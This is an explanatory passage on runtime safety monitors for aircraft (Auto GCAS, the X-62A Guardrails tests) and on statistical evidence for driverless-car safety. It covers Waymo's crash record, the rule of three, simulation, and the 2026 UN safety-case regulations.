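The aircraft is recoverable if m(x) is at least zero and the recovery ends in a state that the backup can keep safe indefinitely, such as level flight above all the terrain. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state never hits the ground if the monitor always switches to the backup while the aircraft is still recoverable. In the 45° dive, m(x) starts at 3,030 feet and shrinks by about 570 feet a second. A monitor that checks ten times a second must switch while m(x) is still at least 57 feet, and sooner if the pilot could steepen the dive between checks.

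This argument does not depend on the quality of the complex controller. The aircraft will still recover if the pilot is asleep or is a neural network that nobody understands. The method therefore takes much less work than proving the complex controller correct, but the assumptions φ have to cover the monitor, the backup and everything they depend on.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design in which even the backup controller does not have to be trusted in advance. The backup produces a sequence of commands, and the monitor simulates it to check that the aircraft would stay safe permanently. If a new sequence fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. The paper applies this to groups of aircraft, with advice adapted from ACAS Xu as the backup, and neither the main controller nor the backup is correct by itself.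 The simulation still has to match the real aircraft and finish in time.

### When the backup cannot help

A monitor fails if its data are wrong or missing. On 6 January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V off its east coast during a night mission. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had said a mission computer fault prevented him from seeing his flight path or altitude. The aircraft had no Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force asked the United States to speed up its installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that the system would not have worked, because it takes its data from the same computer. Auto GCAS also checks its own data and does not intervene if they look unreliable. This follows from the principle of "do no harm", but it leaves the pilot unprotected during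 some of the faults that make a crash more likely.

The method also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft can usually climb into empty sky and stay there until its fuel runs low. A trading firm can use a kill switch, since a program that sends no orders cannot add to its position. A car on a motorway may have no safe fallback, because stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous and pulling over requires a clear lane and a hard shoulder. An aircraft with too little thrust to climb over a ridge may also lack one, so the recovery prediction includes the thrust available.

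A monitor may also need to perceive the same things as the system it checks. Mountains don't move, so Auto GCAS can look them up on a map, but a car's emergency brake has to detect pedestrians. Suppose the driving software misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor with a different sensor also misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. That rises to once in 1,000 if the monitor relies on the driving software's own list of objects, in which case it adds no protection. Real sensors fall between these two cases because fog and darkness can affect several at once.

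### Learned controllers and the X-62A

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but engineers want to put similar monitors around controllers that use it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until researchers can prove enough about neural networks. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, for instance, do not show that a drone avoids collisions.

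The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests autonomous flying. In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues used it to test a monitor called Guardrails on five flights. Auto GCAS takes over completely, whereas Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If λ is 0.75, a pilot command of 0.5 g and a backup command of 1.5 g combine into a command of 1.25 g. The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees, which can keep an aircraft away from a forbidden area without changing its height. Using one backup for several limits avoids conflicts between separate monitors, where one could order a climb that another forbids.

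In 14 tests, the pilot tried to break through the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft above an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and out of the forbidden area, but the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. The measured g-force also exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the command and assumed that the aircraft's response would never overshoot it, but the real controls behaved less simply. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The violations were small, but they show that a theorem about a model holds only approximately for a real jet.

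A human flew the aircraft in every test, although an AI pilot can fly it too. The theorem applies to both, but the flights provide no direct evidence about how the blending works with an AI pilot, which might respond to losing control in ways a person would not.

AI has meanwhile been flying fighters under human supervision. AIAA (2026), the American aerospace institute, relays a report that Air Force test pilots used AI aboard an experimental fighter to evade a simulated missile. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports that six modified F-16s in the VENOM programme now fly with autonomy software, while a human pilot handles take-off and can override it. The pilot now monitors the software, which reverses the roles in Auto GCAS. This works if the pilot has time to notice a problem, but in the 45° dive a pilot who reacts two seconds after the last safe moment is already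 more than 1,100 feet too low.

### Counting the rescues

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch said the system had saved "at least" that many when she announced that Israel would fit it to its own F-16s. The F-16 total has not risen since 2022, when the system had already been credited with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025). With the F-22s included, the count is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

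Experts disagree about what counts as a rescue, because nobody can know whether a pilot would have recovered a second later. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. In the clearest case, recorded on cockpit video, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The system rolled his F-16 upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery.

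Other forces have asked for the system after losing aircraft. The US Navy wrote in a budget request that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Navy is now preparing to install it, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

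### How pilots came to accept it

A 2017 Air Force presentation, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the system at first. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the most important reason for trust was that the system avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued two arrows on the display that move together as a takeover approaches, and a recovery like the one they had learned in training.

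Test pilots know far more about a new system than ordinary pilots do, so researchers then surveyed and interviewed operational F-16 units from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021) summarises the results in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Pilots who had experienced a takeover | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | highly variable, moderate at best |
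| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors had made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. Stories of rescues then spread, and Lyons calls the video of the student's rescue the tipping point. Pilots also practised with a button that starts the same recovery, so they knew what a takeover would feel like. When a new kind of needless takeover appeared, they understood its cause and knew a fix was coming.

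The study can't separate these influences, because they all grew over the same three years. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and those who disliked the system may have been less willing to answer. The laboratory that ran the study had also helped to develop the system. Still, *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), a separate analysis of 142 F-16 pilots, had a similar result. Pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to use it.

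Pilots who switched the system off were rejecting it, despite thousands of successful test recoveries. Good evidence of safety was therefore not enough for acceptance, at least until pilots had heard about it from people they knew. They objected mainly to interference, whereas Weld and Etzioni had expected people to object to danger. A visible record of rescues with few false alarms, and the ability to override the system, won them over. They did not ask for a proof, which is further evidence against the premise that only strong guarantees are credible.

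Too much trust could also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warned in 2015 that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. By the third year of the field study, units had added the arrows to their training for strafing, in which pilots dive to fire at targets on the ground. The arrows may only help pilots judge a dive, but a pilot who relies on them to decide when to pull up gives up the safety margin the system was supposed to add. Major Ken Endicott, who directed operational tests of a related system for the Marine Corps' older F/A-18 Hornets, told Naval Aviation News (2026) that it "doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct."

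## Waymo's crash record and what driverless miles can show

Nobody can define a pedestrian precisely enough to prove mathematically that a driverless car is safe, so the best public evidence of its safety is how often it crashes. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a robotaxi service in several American cities. Unlike its American competitors, it publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver.

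By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than the human benchmark, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. These figures include every crash in which something touched a moving or waiting Waymo, whoever caused it.

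The counts below are calculated from the published rates and percentages. The intervals show how much each result could vary by chance alone, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
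| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The serious-injury count may be too low. Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If six more crashes qualified, the total would be nine and the reduction would be 84%.

### How the human benchmark is built

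Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of how far people drive. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the population it is measuring. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower rate would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

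The second step corrects for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

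The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A robotaxi with a rate of 3.5 would therefore crash more often than the city's average driver, but less often than human drivers would on its routes.

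Waymo cannot adjust its figures for the time of day, because nobody publishes how far people drive at each hour. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures don't measure how well its cars drive in snow.

### The rule of three

Serious crashes are rare and deaths are rarer, so the question is how many miles it takes to learn anything about them. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance p of a fatal crash. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

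(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to drive farther if anyone died. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would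 take 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than people would require 11 billion miles, or about five centuries of driving by the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has not refuted this, since it gathered most of its miles by carrying passengers. But Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million miles in about 16 months. Large differences also take far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the RAND example, so 271 million miles are plenty for judging injury crashes.

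### What can be said about deaths

Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by 28 August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In the second collision, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

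None of these crashes seems to have started with a mistake by the Waymo. But leaving them out would be unfair, because the human figures also include drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

Two of the three deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. The third was in a later crash in Dallas, which is outside the five areas. The RAND benchmark is a poor match for these miles because it counts people killed on all American roads, including freeways. A better benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that human drivers in four of Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

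At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, compared with two for Waymo. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo also considers its mileage too small to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

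The rule of three also works for records that include some crashes, if the 3 is replaced with a larger number. The table shows how far the cars must drive before the upper bound drops to each human rate.

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound | Miles to match 1.09 per 100 million | Miles to match 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 435 million | 215 million |
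| 2 | 6.3 / n | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 711 million | 352 million |

At 4 million miles a week, the five-city total would have passed 286 million in late July, enough to show a rate below 2.2 with two fatal crashes. The death in Dallas came two weeks later. Counting that crash and the miles driven in Dallas, the fleet needs 352 million miles to show the same thing. The conclusion is not yet firm if one more crash can postpone it by four months. Anyone who keeps checking until the numbers look good will overstate the result.

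The city figures imply that Waymo's cars were in two crashes with a serious injury or death in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix. Two of those three crashes were probably fatal, compared with about one in ten such crashes among human drivers. Waymo's cars may avoid most of the crashes they could have caused, leaving mainly those caused by reckless drivers, which are often deadlier. The count may also omit some serious injuries because police reports were missing. With only three crashes, the high share of deaths could also be due to chance.

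### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and much of the evidence. Their peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in Traffic Injury Prevention. Peer reviewers can assess the method but do not audit the company's mileage records. The crash reports are harder to distort because a federal order requires companies to send them to NHTSA. Waymo publishes the list of reports it counted, so others can repeat the calculation.

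Teoh and colleagues counted crashes themselves and avoided Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those on private property, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes, such as a car hit by the arm of a parking gate. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

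In this comparison, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, and in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was about 3% higher than the human rate, though on few miles.

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's adjusted estimate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Even against the lower benchmark, and with trivial incidents removed, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in the area. The exact percentage is open to dispute, but Waymo's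 cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either benchmark.

The IIHS method has its own weakness, because the judgement about calling the police is subjective. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

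Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so its advantage doesn't come just from having new cars. Waymo worked with Swiss Re on the study, which makes it less independent than the IIHS study.

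All of these rates rely on Waymo's mileage. The company would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage but cannot show how often the cars crash. If a car avoids intersection crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share of its crashes. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with Waymo's.

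Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the descriptions of 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. IIHS found that Waymos were hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers, which counts against the possibility that they brake in ways people do not expect, although the difference could be chance.

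Other criticisms are about what the figures leave out. Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluation and notes that severe crashes are still few. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, argues that beating the average human driver is not enough. A car could do that and still drive negligently in some situations, or shift risk onto people who gain nothing from it. The average is also a weak standard because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo accepted part of this criticism in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it set out to compare its software with a driver who behaves safely, and not only with "drivers at their worst".

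For injury crashes on the surface streets of these cities, Waymo's operating record is now credible evidence of safety, even without a formal proof of how the cars behave. That evidence does not extend to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found that Waymo's crash rate was below that of human Uber drivers, while the rate of its rival Cruise was far above it. IIHS could not calculate Cruise's rate from the federal reports because they contain no mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

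### New software and shared mistakes

Waymo can change how its whole fleet drives with a software update, whereas a human driver changes slowly. Its crash figures combine all the software versions it has used since it began operating without human drivers. Waymo says it does this because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group to measure anything.

Pooling miles from different software versions can hide a bad version. Suppose the latest update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for the last 10 million miles. That would add about two serious crashes to the three on record. The pooled figure would still show 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, so nobody could detect the change from that figure.

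By the rule of three, a new software version must drive 3 / 0.21, or about 14 million, miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. The fleet covers that distance in under four weeks. For fatal crashes, the version needs 136 million miles without one, which takes about eight months, and Waymo may have changed the software again by then. Miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence, because an update normally leaves most of the program unchanged. But even a small update can be dangerous, and Knight Capital's losses followed a change to one function.

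Shared software creates another problem, because identical cars may all make the same mistake in the same situation, while a person who misreads a road sign is mostly alone in doing so. In Austin, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past while the stop arm was still out and children were present. A crash record would not reveal this behaviour until a car hit a child, but Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* quotes the school district as saying it had issued 20 citations by 1 December 2025, some after an update that was supposed to fix the fault.

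Evidence about dangers of this kind should be counted in events rather than miles. Suppose a city floods ten times while the cars are in service, and they cope each time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30% on the chance of failure in a flood, and the exact formula gives 26%. The cars could therefore still fail in one flood out of four, however many million dry miles they have driven. If they did, dozens might fail within an hour. The intervals in Waymo's tables do not allow for this because they are calculated as if crashes were independent.

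### The benchmark stops at the freeway entrance

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A crash record is evidence only about the part of that domain where the cars have actually driven. Neither Waymo's benchmark nor the IIHS study can show how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways. The benchmark covers surface streets, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. IIHS also excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in its data took place.

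Waymo's city results may not carry over to freeways. Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. Freeways have no intersections, but they do have rear-end collisions, where Waymo's advantage is smallest, at 48%. Stopping when unsure is also a much worse fallback on a freeway than on a quiet street.

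Understanding AI describes a crash that shows the difference. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles steered around it. A fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while trying to do the same, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The truck's two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to the regulator, but its comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes like this one, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo.

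### What simulation adds

Simulation lets a developer test a new version before it reaches the road, including in situations that a fleet might meet once in a hundred million miles. It can also replay real events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise and counted any collision that followed. The only collision in which a Waymo car struck another vehicle from behind was simulated, and it happened after the other vehicle had cut in and braked.

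Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, which the road record cannot yet establish. But the test included only crashes that people had caused, not new kinds that only a machine would cause.

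Another use is to estimate a crash rate without driving all the miles. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles of real traffic. A simulator can make it happen once in 100 miles, which is 1,000 times as often, and then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If the car meets 100 cut-ins in 10,000 simulated miles and crashes in 5 of them, the estimate is

5 × (1 / 1,000) / 10,000 = 0.5 crashes per million miles

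It would have taken 10 million miles of real traffic to produce those 100 cut-ins. The estimate depends on the figure of one cut-in per 100,000 miles, however. If people cut in five times as often, the true rate is 2.5 per million miles. Like φ in a proof, the cut-in frequency is an assumption about the world that the calculation cannot test.

Outsiders can run such tests too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known the system would mishandle. Testers can identify a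 system this unsafe without driving millions of miles or carrying passengers.

Researchers check a simulator's realism by comparing its traffic with recordings of real traffic. Speeds, gaps between cars, the rates of near misses and crashes, and the types of crashes should all match. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which sets out the method behind the Michigan tests, cites research on this kind of statistical realism. Testers can also repeat some simulated scenarios with a real car on a track to see whether its sensors and brakes perform as the simulator predicts.

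These checks work best for ordinary driving, which has been recorded extensively, and worst for the rare events that make simulation necessary, because few recordings of those exist. A developer can test a simulator's forecast of injury crashes against the 183 that Waymo's cars have had, but can test its forecast of deaths against only a handful.

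## The 2026 United Nations rules that approve driverless cars by safety case

Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles before anyone could judge how often they injured people. A government deciding whether to admit a new driverless car has no such record. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted rules that rely instead on a safety case, the maker's written argument that the car is safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Officials can examine the argument and test the car.

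The forum, known as WP.29, adopted two texts with matching technical requirements, because its members belong to two different treaties.

### Which countries must apply the rules

UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which governments recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. In the formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 in every member country that has neither objected nor chosen to wait. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected start of the new rules as about a month after the vote, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

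Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China, and it doesn't bind any carmaker directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and give its reasons in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

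China has moved faster. Its delegate described a national regulation based on the UN draft but with more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### What a maker has to show

The maker needs a safety management system from the first design until the last car goes out of service. The system consists of the company's own procedures for finding hazards, training staff and controlling changes, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. Knight Capital had no written procedure for checking an installation, so it should have failed a serious audit of this kind.

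The maker writes a safety case to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The case must define the car's operational design domain. Its evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the maker must show that the simulations are realistic enough to rely on. Authorities may demand further tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose scenarios inside the domain, at its edge or outside it, and use the maker's safety claims to decide what to test.

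After a car's release, the rules require prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones, and periodic reports on broader trends, according to the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). Each car must also carry a recorder for safety data.

The rules on driving are mostly qualitative. Sidley quotes one provision from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No provision sets a maximum crash rate.

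### A safety case for a closed street

Suppose a maker wants approval for a robotaxi on city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night but not in snow. One part of its safety case has to deal with construction zones, which have caused trouble for real driverless cars in California. The top claim might be:

*Within its operational design domain, the car poses no unreasonable risk when construction closes the street ahead.*

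Nobody can test this claim directly, so the maker splits it into smaller claims and offers evidence for each. The figures below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the closure from at least 40 metres away | 600 runs on a test track without a miss | Every run used upright cones and standard signs, but some crews just park a lorry across the lane |
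| It stays out of the closed area | A million simulated closures, 300 of them repeated on the track | The simulator never leaves a gap in the cones wide enough for a car |
| It obeys a worker directing traffic | 200 track runs with people signalling to it | The people were company engineers, who knew which gestures it recognises |
| If no route is open, it stops out of the way and remote staff help it leave | Staff answered every call within 30 seconds | The calls came one at a time, but a closure on a busy street could stop 20 cars at once |
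| The maker finds out about failures on the road and corrects them | Weekly reports of cars that entered a closure | A car that fails to recognise a closure doesn't record that it entered one |

The safety case needs a separate argument for the 40 metres in the first row. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 7 metres before braking and 19 metres while braking, for a total of 26 metres. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres, which leaves a margin of about 1 metre.

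By the rule of three, the 600 clean runs are also consistent with the car missing up to 0.5% of closures. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 closures a week would miss about 50 of them, even if every real closure looked like the ones on the track.

Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater, a term borrowed from philosophy. A video of the car driving through a row of cones would show that the second sub-claim is false. Discovering that the distances on the track were measured with a faulty instrument would invalidate the evidence for the first sub-claim but leave the sub-claim itself undecided. The defeater involving the parked lorry is harder to notice because all 600 results are genuine, even though they don't support a claim about closures without cones.

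The maker could address that doubt by testing parked lorries, or it could narrow the claim to closures with proper signs and declare all others outside the car's operational design domain. Narrowing the claim is cheaper but may not work, because the car would have to recognise an unsigned closure to know that it should not be there.

Even if all five sub-claims are true, the top claim may be false. For example, a worker could step out from behind a digger outside the cones, which nothing in the table covers. A safety case therefore also needs a reason to believe that its list of sub-claims is complete. True sub-claims only make the top claim more believable, whereas true premises in a mathematical proof guarantee the conclusion. However, the maker can offer evidence about the operating assumptions, such as what real closures look like, which would have to be assumed in a proof.

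The UN rules make a safety case a condition of approval, and UL 4600 is a guide to writing and checking one. The American safety organisation UL first issued this voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products in 2020, and its main author was Koopman, the critic of the industry's safety claims. It lists what a safety case must address, with examples of hazards and common mistakes, so that an assessor can ask whether the maker thought of each one. It doesn't set a braking distance or a crash rate. A company can work through the list and still argue badly, but the list makes it harder to overlook a whole topic.

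### The competent and careful driver

A claim of "no unreasonable risk" needs a standard of comparison. Regulation 185 sets that standard above the average driver, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in the Department for Transport's British consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

But nobody has measured a competent and careful driver, and the rules leave much of the definition to the maker. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which makers would explain how they apply the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. A maker could compare the car with a model of a good driver, or list the behaviour expected of a good driver and check whether the car shows it.

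The choice of model driver can decide whether a car passes the comparison. For example, a model driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 50 km/h in about 30 metres. One who reacts in 0.8 seconds and brakes equally hard stops in about 25 metres. A car that needs 28 metres is safer than the first driver but less safe than the second, and a maker could call either driver competent and careful.

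National authorities are trying to define the idea more precisely. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Britain prefers to describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Consumer Reports asked American regulators to explain how they would measure equivalence before relying on it, since without objective criteria neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can tell whether a car complies.

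### Why regulators chose an argument over fixed tests

Vehicle rules have traditionally worked like an exam with published questions. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, is partly like this. Its text, which Lexploria reproduces, sets the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front:

minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

At 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres a second, the time gap is 1.6 seconds and the distance is 26.7 metres. At 30 km/h, the gap is 1.3 seconds and the distance is 10.8 metres. An inspector can measure the distance to determine whether the car passes.

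A closed street can vary in too many ways for an inspector to test them all. Six arrangements of cones, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five signals from workers and six patterns of traffic already make 2,880 combinations, without counting variations such as a parked lorry. A maker that knew which combinations the inspector would use could also tune the car to pass those tests and little else. Even Regulation 157 falls back on the standard of a competent and careful driver for conditions that its specific paragraphs don't cover.

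A required crash rate would avoid the need to list situations, but the Department for Transport rejected a numerical target for Britain. Trials there will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time. The government also has to decide before the cars are in general use, so crash figures arrive too late. Kalra and Paddock identified this problem in 2016, and Waymo's record does not solve it for a company just starting out.

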